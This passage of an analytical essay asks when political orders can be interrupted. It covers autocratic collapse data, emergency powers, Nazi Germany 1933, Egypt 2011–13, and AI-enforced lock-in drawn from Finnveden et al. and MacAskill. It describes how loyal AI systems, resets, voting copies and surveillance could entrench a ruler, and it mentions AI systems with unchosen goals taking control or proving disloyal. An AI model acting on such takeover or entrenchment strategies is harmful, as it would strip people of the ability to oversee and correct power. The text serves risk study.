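Geddes, Wright and Frantz report in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* that more than half of the autocratic regimes that ended between 1946 and 2010 gave way to another autocracy. Democracy became a more likely outcome after the Cold War. From 1990 to 2010, it followed about two-thirds of the collapses of dominant-party regimes and about half of the collapses of personal dictatorships.

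How a regime ended made a larger difference. Over the whole period, democracy followed fewer than one in five endings by coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion, but nearly three-quarters of endings by election or a change of rules by insiders. Part of that gap comes from the definitions. A regime counts as voted out only if an opponent wins a competitive election and takes office, and a country where that happens is already close to democracy. The comparison also doesn't account for other differences between countries, such as strong opposition parties, which make a real election more likely and help democracy last.

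When a regime gave way to democracy, 60 per cent of its leaders escaped exile, prison and violent death, compared with 27 per cent when a new autocracy took over. A ruler who expects to lose therefore has some reason to negotiate with democrats. Personal dictators have less reason, because only 36 per cent of them escaped punishment even when democracy followed. Opponents had to force out more than 80 per cent of personal dictatorships, and forced exits lead to democracy less often than any other kind.

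Prolonged disorder is harder to count, because it can overlap with the other outcomes. The fall of autocratic monarchies gives some idea of the risk. Of the eight countries where one ended after 1945, only Nepal became a democracy, and Yemen, Ethiopia and Afghanistan had long civil wars.

The data end in 2010, so the Arab uprisings of 2011 are a small test of the later rates. Geddes and colleagues gave Tunisia and Egypt a 67 per cent chance of democracy each, and Libya and Yemen 50 per cent, which implies two or three democracies among the four. They also warned that violence in the uprisings would lower these odds. Only Tunisia's democracy, which lasted until 2021, survived for more than about two years. Four connected cases are too few to discard a base rate, but other later figures are not encouraging either. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's data, which run to 2019, imply that democracy followed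 in 44 per cent of cases where a regime fell within a year of losing a leader who had ruled for 20 years or more.

The world has also become less democratic since then. SweDev's *V-Dem Democracy Report 2026* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of the world's people lived under autocratic rule at the end of 2025. That figure doesn't measure the outcomes of collapses, but it is a reason to suspect that the rates from 1990 to 2010 are too optimistic for today.

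### Emergency powers

Elected leaders can use an opening too. A state of emergency lets a government bypass parliament or suspend some rights to deal with a threat. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

The two political scientists described an earlier version in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They measured erosion with ratings from the V-Dem Institute, which draws on the judgments of more than 3,000 country experts, and counted 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. After allowing for factors such as economic development and inequality, they estimated the increase at 59 per cent. When serious erosion coincided with an emergency, democracy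 later collapsed 86 per cent of the time.

The increase is relative. If 2 in 100 democracies began to erode in an ordinary year, 3.5 in 100 would do so under an emergency.

Reverse causation is a bigger problem. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts has a reason to declare an emergency, and an attempted coup can cause both the emergency and the decline in democracy. In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) partly accepted this, writing that an emergency may be a symptom of a democracy already in serious trouble and may also speed up its decline.

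Turkey fits that description. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a five-country comparison, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government was already tightening its control of the media and the courts before the failed 2016 coup. During the two-year emergency that followed, it purged the civil service and the universities, closed newspapers, and replaced the parliamentary system with a presidential one while its opponents could barely campaign. The emergency helped Erdoğan achieve his existing ambitions much faster. The comparison covers only countries where democracy had declined, so it cannot show how often emergencies pass without harm.

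Natural disasters partly avoid this problem, because governments don't cause events such as earthquakes. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* studies consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. It finds that emergencies over man-made domestic events were associated with democratic decline, but emergencies over natural disasters were not. If this is right, much of the damage comes from the political conflict behind an emergency or from leaders who exploit it, and less from emergency powers themselves.

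Other research attributes more of the harm to emergency powers. *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test*, from the University of California institute IGCC, reports that repeated natural disasters make democratic backsliding 1.5 times more likely, mainly because emergency measures are hard to reverse and become a habit. The two findings could both be true, since a country might recover from one flood but still be weakened by five. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mostly in other ways, by expanding the state's security apparatus and making politics more corrosive.

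Emergency powers therefore probably speed up a decline that a leader has already begun, and the 75 per cent figure likely overstates their independent effect.

### Germany, February and March 1933

By 1933, Germany's president, Paul von Hindenburg, had been signing emergency decrees for nearly three years, because no government could hold a majority in parliament. On 30 January he appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor, in a cabinet with only two other Nazis. The conservative ministers expected to control him. They also agreed to a new election on 5 March.

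On the evening of 27 February, fire gutted the Reichstag, the parliament building. Police arrested a young Dutch communist, Marinus van der Lubbe, at the scene. Most historians think he acted alone, but the Nazis announced that a communist uprising had begun.

On 28 February, Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly, and allowed the police to hold people without trial. It also let the central government take over the states. It had no end date and stayed in force until 1945. Police and Nazi paramilitaries arrested thousands of communists within days.

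The Nazis won only 44 per cent of the vote on 5 March, even after a campaign of terror. Their nationalist allies gave them a narrow majority, but changing the constitution required two-thirds of the votes cast. Over the following days, the government used the decree to take control of the states it did not already run, including Bavaria on 9 March.

On 23 March, the Reichstag met in an opera house surrounded by stormtroopers and passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94. The act let the cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that broke the constitution. The government had kept out all 81 communists, and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats were in prison, in hiding or otherwise absent. Their votes alone would not have stopped the act, because 444 votes in a full chamber of 647 would have been 69 per cent, above the two-thirds required. The 73 members of the Catholic Centre Party could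 have blocked it in a full chamber, but they voted for it, partly from fear and partly because Hitler had promised to respect the Church.

The Enabling Act passed 24 days after the Reichstag fire. By mid-July the Nazis were the only legal party. No later opening inside Germany was enough to remove them, and the regime ended only when foreign armies defeated it.

The fire was more an opportunity than a cause, because Hitler already had the chancellorship and a private army and would probably have found another pretext. But it saved him time and frightened people who might have objected. He used that time to remove the parties, courts and state governments that could have used the next opening against him. Challengers who want a better order also need to make their changes last, but they can do so without destroying everyone else's ability to replace them.

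### Egypt, 2011 to 2013

Egypt's opening benefited organisations that had existed long before it. Protests began on 25 January 2011, and on 11 February President Hosni Mubarak resigned and a council of generals took over. The young people who had organised the first protests had no party, but the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement founded in 1928, had members in every province and decades of experience running charities. Its alliance won nearly half the seats in the parliamentary elections that ended in January 2012.

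In the first round of the presidential election that May, the Brotherhood's Mohamed Morsi won 25 per cent and Ahmed Shafiq, Mubarak's last prime minister, won 24 per cent. Two candidates who belonged to neither camp together took 38 per cent. If their supporters had united behind one of them, that candidate might have led. In the runoff, voters had to choose between the Brotherhood and the old regime, and Morsi won with 52 per cent.

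The old institutions had kept working. In June, two days before the second round, the constitutional court dissolved the new lower house, and the generals took over its powers. Morsi removed the most senior generals in August and appointed Abdel Fattah el-Sisi as defence minister. In November he barred the courts from overturning his decrees, which turned many of his non-Islamist voters against him. Huge crowds demanded his resignation on 30 June 2013, and on 3 July Sisi deposed him. Six weeks later, security forces killed at least 800 people while clearing his supporters' protest camp in Cairo. Sisi became president in 2014 with an official 97 per cent of the vote.

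Mubarak's fall removed a ruler and his party but left the army, the police and most of the courts in place. The state of emergency, which had run almost continuously since 1981, lapsed in May 2012 but returned in August 2013. Many who had protested against Mubarak welcomed the army's return because they feared the Brotherhood more. A restoration can therefore have considerable public support if the first winners of an opening use it badly.

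The result could have been different. Tunisia's Islamist party also won its country's first free election and faced mass protests in 2013. It agreed to step down in favour of a neutral government after talks that the main trade union helped to lead, and the country adopted a new constitution in January 2014. Tunisia's army was also much smaller and had less to protect, so the agreement was not the only difference.

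### Could a catastrophe be worth having?

Some arrangements might be so bad and so durable that only a global catastrophe could end them. This suggests a disturbing argument that, if the world were ruled by a tyranny that would otherwise be permanent, a disaster that killed most people but allowed civilisation to recover would at least give humanity another attempt. 80,000 Hours consider permanent totalitarian rule as bad as extinction or worse, because it would leave billions of people with very little hope of recovery. If so, almost any second chance could seem worth having.

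Let r be the chance that civilisation recovers from the catastrophe, and x the chance that the tyranny would eventually end without one. If a good future is equally likely to follow in either case, the catastrophe improves the odds of a good future only if r is greater than x, leaving aside the deaths it would cause. In a true lock-in, x is close to zero by definition, so arithmetic alone does not refute the argument.

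The main argument against it is that billions of people would die, many of them slowly, for a benefit that might never come. On many moral views, no such benefit could justify this.

Nobody could know x well enough either. People living under a harsh regime in its fortieth year might well believe it is permanent, but so far such beliefs have always been wrong. Using what it calls a highly simplified calculation, 80,000 Hours puts the chance that stable totalitarianism ever occurs below 1 per cent. If that is roughly right, a catastrophe would nearly always hit a world that still had better ways to improve.

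A catastrophe is also a poor opportunity to reopen a locked-in outcome, because famine would leave most people with no time for politics. Rulers, who have bunkers, guards and stores of food, might be the first to reorganise.

### Would good values recover?

The simple version of the argument assumed that a good future is as likely after a catastrophe as without one. Nick Beckstead disputed this in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2015), arguing that a catastrophe could stall or reverse social progress, especially if it hit open societies hardest and left authoritarian ones relatively stronger. MacAskill expects the culture that emerged afterwards to be less cooperative, less trusting and less open to changing its moral views. He also thinks the world today is more democratic than we should expect it to be if history ran again.

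Democracy might survive a nuclear war or be reinvented after one. Australia and New Zealand would be among the countries best able to feed themselves in a nuclear winter, so democracies might survive at a higher rate than other countries. Some form of democracy also seems to have arisen independently in several places, including ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois Confederacy and Tlaxcala in Mexico, so if dozens of separate societies survive, one of them might reinvent it. But these are few cases for several thousand years of history, and scholars disagree about how democratic some of these societies were.

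No catastrophe on this scale has happened since states first formed, so the historical evidence comes from smaller ones. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people around 1350. During the plague, mobs in many towns massacred Jews, whom they accused of poisoning wells. In England, surviving labourers could demand higher wages and serfdom declined, but in much of eastern Europe landlords later tightened it. Whether serfdom declined or tightened apparently depended on how strong the landlords and towns already were.

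Even if values eventually recovered, it might be too late. One state could recover first and dominate a weakened world before others rebuilt their armies, and it might still have the old world's knowledge of surveillance and weapons. If survivors developed advanced AI during a harsh and fearful century, they might build that century's values into institutions meant to last. The disaster would then have replaced the original lock-in with a worse one.

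The evidence does not show whether a civilisation that recovered from a catastrophe would have better or worse values. There is therefore no basis for confidence that its values would be at least as good, which the case for welcoming a catastrophe requires.

### Why not close every window?

Preventing every opening might avoid these dangers, but it would also protect every bad arrangement that already exists. 80,000 Hours points out that totalitarian regimes have so far fallen to foreign enemies, internal resistance or failed successions. A world that had removed all three would have no obvious way to end the next such regime.

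Safety measures can cause lock-in. 80,000 Hours notes that preventing the misuse of powerful technology may require global monitoring and enforcement, and that a totalitarian group could capture the institutions that carry it out. The economist Bryan Caplan particularly worries that governments will accept widespread surveillance out of fear of disasters. 80,000 Hours does not claim to know how to make this trade-off.

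A better aim is to make each opening less dangerous, so that whoever wins it can govern but cannot easily prevent the next one. Three conditions seem to help, though the support is stronger for some than for others.

**Dispersed power.** On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The constitution lets a majority of the Assembly's members end martial law, and within three hours 190 of them had got into the building and voted to end it. The Israel Democracy Institute credits the crowds that gathered, the parliament's staff and some hesitation within the security forces. None of these groups answered only to Yoon. In Germany in 1933, many who would have resisted were already in prison when parliament voted on the Enabling Act.

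Statistical studies give moderate support for dispersing power as a safeguard against abuse. Peltz found that governments were less likely to abuse emergencies in countries with an independent high court and opposition parties able to investigate the government. But Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that during the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that the risk was higher where the rule of law was better. One possible reason is that strict rules are easier to break than loose ones, although the study also found a higher risk where constitutions gave governments more freedom in an emergency. Dispersing power can also prevent reform, because groups that can block a tyrant can block a reformer too.

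Negotiated endings had much better outcomes than forced ones in the data from Geddes and colleagues, and Spain after Franco and Tunisia in 2013 fit the pattern. The evidence that agreed procedures caused the difference is weaker, because of the definitions used and because moderate rulers are more willing to negotiate. Agreements also usually leave the old elite with some of its power.

Experts widely recommend **time limits on emergency powers**. V-Dem counts it as a violation of democratic standards when a government expands its emergency powers without an end date and oversight, but this standard does not show that end dates work. Peltz found that the design of emergency rules affects the risk of abuse, which is at most indirect evidence that they do. Hungary's government has repeatedly renewed or replaced its states of emergency since 2015, first over migration, then the pandemic, then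 the war in Ukraine.

A time limit restrains a leader only if someone else decides whether to extend it. The Enabling Act was due to expire on 1 April 1937. A Reichstag made up entirely of Nazis and their guests renewed it that year and again in 1939, and in 1943 Hitler extended it himself.

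## Could an order enforced by advanced AI be interrupted and then changed?

Foreign armies ended Hitler's regime, and defections and uprisings have ended others. These regimes were vulnerable because they had rivals they didn't control or needed people to run them. An order that AI systems ran and defended across the whole world might have neither weakness.

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, makes the most detailed case that an order enforced by advanced AI could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. It focuses on what would be technically feasible and says much less about whether anyone would build such an order.

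### How the order would work

The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any individual person. It does not require AI that is much more intelligent than people.

The founders of the order would start by recording what they want. A written constitution leaves gaps, and once its drafters are dead, nobody can ask them about problems they didn't foresee. With AGI, the founders could explain their aims to an AI system at length, work through many hard cases with it, and store the system. Later officials could run it and ask for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of interpreting what they wrote.

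The order also needs staff. Human officials and soldiers care about other things, such as status and survival, so they never fully share their employer's aims. AI systems might share them fully if someone solves the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. The problem remains unsolved, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that lock-in requires solving only an easier version, in which the systems need not be smarter than people. They can also be slow and expensive, because a ruler without rivals could ban faster but less reliable systems.

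These systems would have to keep the same goals while learning about a changing world. The order could reset them often to a version it had already tested, and use systems that had learned little to supervise those that had learned a lot. For difficult decisions, it could start several fresh copies, brief each one differently and take a majority vote. For illustration, suppose each copy has a 1 in 100 chance of giving a ruling the founders would have rejected. If the copies err independently, a majority of five would be wrong about once in 100,000 rulings.

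Finally, the order has to defend itself. The argument is about a dominant institution, one that has uncontested military and economic power and acts to keep it. It could build enough loyal AI systems to outnumber everyone else. It would mainly need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival of similar strength, or settling parts of space beyond its reach.

In the extreme case, an AI system could watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain. Doing so for eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's economic output at the time. But they cite estimates that the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, a hundredfold fall would take between 8 and 26 years and reduce the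 cost to about 7 per cent of 2022 output. They suspect that much less surveillance would be enough.

MacAskill describes how rulers who could choose the preferences of new AI systems, and eventually of children, could create a population that sincerely supports them. Kuran's surprise revolutions, in which a small shock exposes hidden dislike of a regime, could not happen there because there would be no hidden dislike to expose.

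People might also make their own beliefs permanent. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who uses future technology to make himself unable to doubt his faith. If such a person held power and did not age, waiting for him to reconsider would be hopeless.

### Four things that made past governments unstable

A world government would face neither foreign intervention nor comparison with foreigners who live better. Foreign intervention has ended many regimes, including the Aztec empire, which lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their native allies conquered it. Seeing foreigners live better can also weaken a regime. Finnveden and colleagues report Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

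AI could help one country dominate, though it would not automatically unite the world. MacAskill expects that if AI greatly speeds up technological progress, even a small lead could soon become decisive. He also describes how separate orders could last side by side if territory became far easier to defend than to attack, since each ruler could then keep what they had indefinitely. This might be especially likely in space, where whoever first settled a star system could hold it from then on.

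The effect of ageing and death is harder to judge. Finnveden and colleagues report Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also report an analysis by the futurist Anders Sandberg, which indicates that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Both could be right, because Caplan's claim is about the ideology of regimes and Sandberg's is about how long individual rulers last.

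Sandberg's figure also describes a world in which dictators still face all the dangers other than ageing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dictator has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing power in some other way, and would otherwise die of old age after 30 years in office. Ending ageing would extend his expected rule by about five months. If AI had already cut the other dangers to 1 per cent a year, ending ageing would extend it by 74 years. An AI ruler would not age at all. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could upload his mind to a computer and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

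New technologies have also changed which values prevail. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would disappear once a society had invented everything important. Finnveden and colleagues think new technologies could stop having this effect much earlier, because no invention is likely to let a powerless group overtake one that already controls nearly all the wealth, weapons and AI systems.

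Rebels usually need insiders to help them or stand aside, as some did in Portugal in 1974 and Moscow in 1991. If loyal AI systems did the work of soldiers and police, nobody would be left in those jobs to defect. Rebels without inside help would have to defeat a vastly stronger opponent.

80,000 Hours points out that new technology could also help challengers, for example by making it easier to share information. This help would matter most while the two sides were still fairly evenly matched.

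### Why a local failure would not open a window

Suppose an AI-run order keeps everything it needs to rebuild itself at each of ten sites around the world, and each site has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in any given week. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same week is 1 in 100 billion billion. An earthquake might destroy one site, but the order would build a replacement from the other nine.

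Stored information is even easier to protect. Error-correcting codes add redundant data so that a computer can detect and repair damage. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could use these codes and enough copies to preserve a description of its goals without errors for millions or even billions of years.

An order like this would make all three conditions for a usable window hard to meet. A local failure would not disable it, because it would not depend on any single leader, building or machine. Challengers would struggle to get ready, because the order could detect long preparation of the kind Solidarity needed.

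AI would most affect the third condition, that a change must sustain itself before the incumbent recovers. When a human ruler dies, the people around them need time to agree on a successor, who may have different aims. An institution that lost an AI official could start an identical copy within minutes. If the outage in the payment-app example had lasted one hour instead of ten days, only about 0.2 per cent of the town would have switched to the new app, and they would soon have switched back.

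### Assumptions and confidence

The argument for near-permanent stability rests on three main assumptions besides AGI: that someone solves the alignment problem well enough, that one institution gains uncontested dominance at least for a time, and that this institution acts to keep its power. An institution with different goals might step aside or let its citizens change it by voting.

If the first assumption fails, people may still be unable to change the order. Finnveden and colleagues think that if developers keep building more capable AI without solving alignment, the likely result is a world run by AI systems with goals that nobody chose. People there might have no more opportunity to change things than they would under a human tyrant with loyal AI.

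The three consider the claims about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, but are less certain that AI systems could be made to share an institution's goals and keep them. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't show that they have ruled out every source of drift.

They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating. If it gave up economic growth and new ideas, its officials would meet few situations that the founders had not foreseen. Lasting a trillion years would require space travel and some luck with physics. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they still think this is more likely than not to be possible, and they regard a probability of at least 20 per cent as fairly robust.

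The argument is weakest on drift. A majority vote corrects errors only if the copies make different ones. If all five copies learned the same fact and drew the same unwelcome conclusion from it, the vote would be unanimous. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a cautious institution could keep its systems away from troublesome information, and could even halt philosophy or technological progress. That would probably work, but an institution that stopped developing technology too early might never leave Earth, and the expanding Sun would eventually destroy it.

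They also allow that careful moral thinking might lead every institution to similar values, wherever it started. In that case, only institutions that refused to think about certain questions could lock in different values.

If an AI-run order did change its values, this would resemble Suárez's reform of Franco's system more than an interruption. Outside challengers could not plan for it, and the new values might not be better.

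### What could still interrupt it

A global catastrophe could reach every site at once, but natural ones are rare. Ord estimates about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century that a natural disaster causes human extinction or permanent collapse. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly because their dust can block sunlight for years and kill crops. AI systems running on nuclear power or stored fuel could survive that, and no biological pandemic could infect them. A natural disaster might therefore kill most possible challengers and leave the order intact.

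Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control the order would need. They wonder whether a hack could cause worldwide trouble in a very centralised world but not in a more decentralised one. The calculation about ten sites assumed independent failures, but ten copies of the same software have the same flaws. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that disabled every copy, adding a hundred more sites would not reduce that chance.

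Running several different kinds of AI system could protect the order against cyberattack, because one flaw would not affect them all. But keeping different systems loyal to the same goals is harder than checking identical copies, so this protection may make drift from those goals more likely.

Of the exceptions, a cyberattack seems the most likely to cause a sudden, worldwide interruption. It would allow change only if a challenger could act before the order restored its systems. The attackers would be the best prepared to do this, but they might want to rule the world themselves.

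Alien civilisations are the remaining exception, because they could already be as powerful as the order when the two first met. According to the models that Finnveden and colleagues consider best, that meeting is probably billions of years away. If the order lasted long enough without meeting any aliens, it might never meet them, because the expansion of space is expected to put all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies out of reach in about 150 billion years.

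### Would competition keep the future open?

Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might make lock-in possible. In a later post, *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his original discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident about it. He thinks most of his wider case would survive without lock-in, because people would still have only one chance to shape the transition to a world run by something very different from themselves.

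The economist Robin Hanson criticised the lock-in claim on his blog, Overcoming Bias. By Karnofsky's account, Hanson's objection is that even a government with complete control at home can be attacked from outside, so competition between societies could keep the world changing. Karnofsky agrees that technology seems less likely to remove this source of change than to remove ageing or natural disasters.

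He offers three reasons why it might still disappear. Whoever automates scientific research first, even by a few months, could soon be the equivalent of several centuries ahead. The major powers might see this danger and agree to divide up the galaxy. Or space settlements might be much easier to defend than to attack.

Even if competition continued, people might not be able to correct the outcome. The most aggressive and hardest-working beings could outcompete the others and fill the galaxy with their own kind. No ruler would have chosen that outcome, and individuals who disliked it would have little chance of changing it. Hanson's objection is therefore good evidence that a ruler couldn't preserve whatever values they like, but weaker evidence that challengers would get a usable window for changing the order.

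To keep its future open, a society has to keep rejecting lock-in. Karnofsky points out that a society that rejects lock-in can later change its mind, and that a few years under a government that wants lock-in might then be enough to establish it indefinitely.

### Would evolution undermine it?

Evolution seems to be another reason to doubt that any political order could be permanent. Over thousands of generations, people who were better at evading or resisting their rulers might leave more descendants. A ruling family would change too, since children do not reliably inherit their parents' ambition or ability. On this view, the subjects of an AI ruler that never changes will eventually find its weaknesses, much as prey evolve ways to escape a predator, while an AI ruler that adapts will no longer be the same ruler.

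The objection is persuasive for human dynasties, but the dilemma is mistaken because an order can change its methods without changing its goals. A police force, for example, can change its tactics every month while enforcing the same law. An AI-run institution could also revise its methods in days, while human evolution takes many generations. With enough control over reproduction or genetics, it could direct its subjects' evolution.

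Natural selection also needs inherited variation. Biological copying produces mutations, but error correction can make accidental changes to software extremely rare. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems would still diverge as they learned different things in different places, but they expect resets and supervision to keep those differences small. Evolution is therefore a reason to worry about drift among the AI systems, but people challenging the order can't rely on it much.

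### Is the idea based on an outdated picture of AI?

Another criticism is that people worry about AI locking in values only because they first imagined AI as a machine with a goal written into its code. Today's leading AI systems instead learn from enormous amounts of data, and their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that researchers only partly understand.

Finnveden and colleagues think an AI system's values might be spread across many habits and patterns of thought, as human values seem to be, which is why they discuss at length how those values could drift. Copying and resetting would still work, since they work on any digital system, including one that nobody fully understands. In MacAskill's version of the argument, the order stores copies of a neural network's weights in several places and reloads the original to check its successors.

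The criticism does somewhat weaken the assumption that someone will solve alignment. It's easier to preserve an AI system exactly than to know that it has the right goals, so a ruler could make many perfect copies of a system and discover too late that it was never loyal.

### How likely is permanent totalitarian rule?

In 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism: an overview*, Stephen Clare puts the chance of this kind of entrenchment over roughly the next century at about 0.3 per cent, or 1 in 330. He multiplies three guesses: a 25 per cent chance that technology makes it possible, a 25 per cent chance that some leader or group then tries it, and a 5 per cent chance that they succeed.

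An earlier version of Clare's article put the chance of permanent totalitarianism at about 1 in 30,000. It multiplied a 10 per cent chance that AI gives someone a decisive advantage, a 3 per cent chance that a totalitarian state gets that advantage, and a 1 per cent chance that the state then entrenches itself forever. Readers objected that this was far too low, partly because a democracy or a company might gain the advantage and become totalitarian later. The new estimate is about a hundred times higher, and a change that large suggests that neither estimate rests on much evidence.

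Caplan has estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5 per cent per century, so it is closer to Clare's estimate than it looks. The estimates still cover different events, because Clare's is for permanent entrenchment and includes entrenchment in a single large country.

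Clare puts the chance of success at only 5 per cent, partly because he expects other countries to resist. He argues that a permanent totalitarian superpower would be bad for all of them, so most have a strong incentive to prevent it. But autocracies often help one another. Germany, Italy and Japan were allies in the Second World War, and North Korea sent soldiers to help Russia fight Ukraine. Democracies might also decide that a war was not worth fighting if the regime stayed within its own borders. If the chance of success were 50 per cent instead, the overall risk would be about 3 per cent.

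Permanent control over part of the world therefore seems more likely than permanent control over all of it. A regime that controlled only part of the world would still have neighbours, so foreign pressure could eventually interrupt it. Advanced technology would remove that possibility too if it made every border easy to defend.

MacAskill expects events this century to have much larger lasting effects than Clare's figure might suggest. He thinks the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control. Both estimates can be reasonable because MacAskill counts many non-totalitarian outcomes, such as which country becomes dominant or how people first divide up the stars.

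### Before the order is complete

A dominant institution run by AI would take time to build, and until it was finished, people could interrupt it in more familiar ways. But MacAskill warns that the point of no return could come well before the technology for permanent rule exists. Rulers who secured power for ten years could use that time to secure twenty more, a process he calls lock-in escape velocity. He thinks it may already be possible to start this process.

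Rulers might start building an AI-enforced order for defensive reasons. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could make wars and shifts of power much faster, so leaders might need unusually stable institutions to stay safe for the rest of their lives. MacAskill adds that widespread surveillance could protect people from new biological weapons and the government from its opponents. Once a government had paid for such a system, extending its use would be fairly cheap.

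Today's AI only partly supports entrenchment. Governments already use it to recognise faces and censor what people write online, but they still depend on human officers to make arrests, soldiers to guard the government, engineers to maintain the data centres, and other workers to keep the power on. If enough of these people refuse to work, they can interrupt an order that AI helps to run.

That leverage would probably disappear unevenly. A ruler might automate the police long before the power stations, so technicians could still be able to stop the state after soldiers no longer could. Challengers would therefore do better to ask which jobs the government can't yet automate than whether AI has reached some general level of ability. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would reduce this leverage further.

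Advanced AI also depends on chips that few companies can make. TSMC manufactures most of the leading ones in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A government that lost access to new chips would struggle to expand its AI systems. But existing chips keep working for years, so an embargo would be more likely to weaken those systems slowly than to interrupt them suddenly. A government could also prepare for an embargo by stockpiling chips or learning to make its own.

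Foreign rivals may be the most important protection in this period. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill argued that it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence together than for any single actor to build it. A coalition would give several governments a say, but it could itself become a dominant institution if its members came to agree too closely or one of them took control. MacAskill also argued against trying to lock in today's best guesses about a good future, since they may contain errors nobody can see yet.

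Interruptions before the order is complete are much more promising than later ones, but a failed attempt could speed up its completion. A ruler whose soldiers hesitated during a crisis would have an obvious reason to replace them with machines before the next one.

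## Over very long periods, how likely is a usable window?

Even an order guarded by loyal machines might seem certain to fail eventually. Over a million years there will be asteroids, software faults and foolish decisions, and challengers need only one that is serious enough. If every such order eventually fails, no lock-in is permanent, and people under a bad one only have to wait.

Whether this is right depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an arrangement ends, given that it has lasted so far. Nobody has measured this rate for a world order, so the numbers here are illustrative unless attributed to a named author.

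### If the hazard rate never changes

With a constant hazard rate r, an arrangement lasts 1/r on average, and its chance of surviving to time t is e⁻ʳᵗ. If r is 1 in 1,000 per year, the arrangement has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. If r is a thousand times smaller, the same two chances apply to one million and ten million years. The chance of survival still tends to zero as t grows, so the intuition is correct for any constant hazard above zero.

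A long record of survival limits how large r can be, but often only loosely. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) cites an estimate that humanity, having lasted 200,000 years, can expect at least 87,000 more before natural causes end it. At a hazard rate of 1 in 87,000 per year, a species would have only a 10 per cent chance of lasting 200,000 years, so a much higher rate is hard to believe. By the same 10 per cent standard, a regime in its fortieth year could have a hazard rate of nearly 6 per cent a year, which would give it only 17 more years on average.

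Greaves and MacAskill call a state of the world persistent if the expected time the world spends in it, once there, is extremely long. Their examples are humanity's existence, its extinction, and futures in which an AI system holds power. A persistent state doesn't have to last forever. A state with a constant one-in-a-million chance of ending each year qualifies, though it will almost certainly end within ten million years.

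How long a state persists also depends on how one describes it. If humans died out, they would almost certainly not evolve again. But MacAskill, in his essay for Forethought, thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if most other mammals survived.

### Events that erase a difference

Christian Tarsney uses a constant hazard to ask how long the effects of a present choice can last in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). His example compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries with spending it on reducing the risk of human extinction. He assumes that spending it on extinction risk raises the chance that civilisation exists in 1,000 years by 2 in 100 trillion.

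That difference lasts until an event outside the model overrides it. A negative event, such as a war that destroys civilisation, puts the world into the bad state, and a positive event, such as the evolution of another intelligent species, puts it into the good one. After either, the world is in the same state whether or not anyone spent the money. The combined rate of both kinds of event is r, and e⁻ʳᵗ is the chance that neither has happened by time t.

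With cautious assumptions about everything else, Tarsney finds that reducing extinction risk does more expected good than public health if the events happen less than about once every 7,400 years (r below about 0.000135 per year). This assumes that people settle other star systems. If people stay on Earth, the events must happen less than about once every 83 million years.

Tarsney is fairly confident that r is below 1 in 100 per year, but he sees no clear reason to rule out values as low as 1 in 100 billion billion. The average wait for an event could therefore be anywhere from a century to a million times longer than the stars are likely to burn. These figures are for extinction. He suspects that r is higher for reforms of institutions or values, because later generations can more easily undo those reforms or achieve them anyway.

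Tarsney holds r constant partly for simplicity and partly because he wants assumptions unfavorable to longtermism. He also points out that people a century ago could hardly have imagined the dangers that most worry us now. New technology may keep creating new dangers. For someone hoping to outlast a tyranny, though, a constant rate is the optimistic assumption, because it guarantees that the tyranny eventually ends.

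### If the hazard falls

MacAskill doubts that we can infer much about the far future from how turbulent history has been so far. In the Forethought essay, he compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always settles in one slot. One way history could settle is through lock-in escape velocity, in which rulers use each secure period to gain another twice as long.

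He gives no figure for the chance of failure in each period, though the result depends heavily on it. The table compares three possibilities, each starting with a 10 per cent chance of failure in the first ten years.

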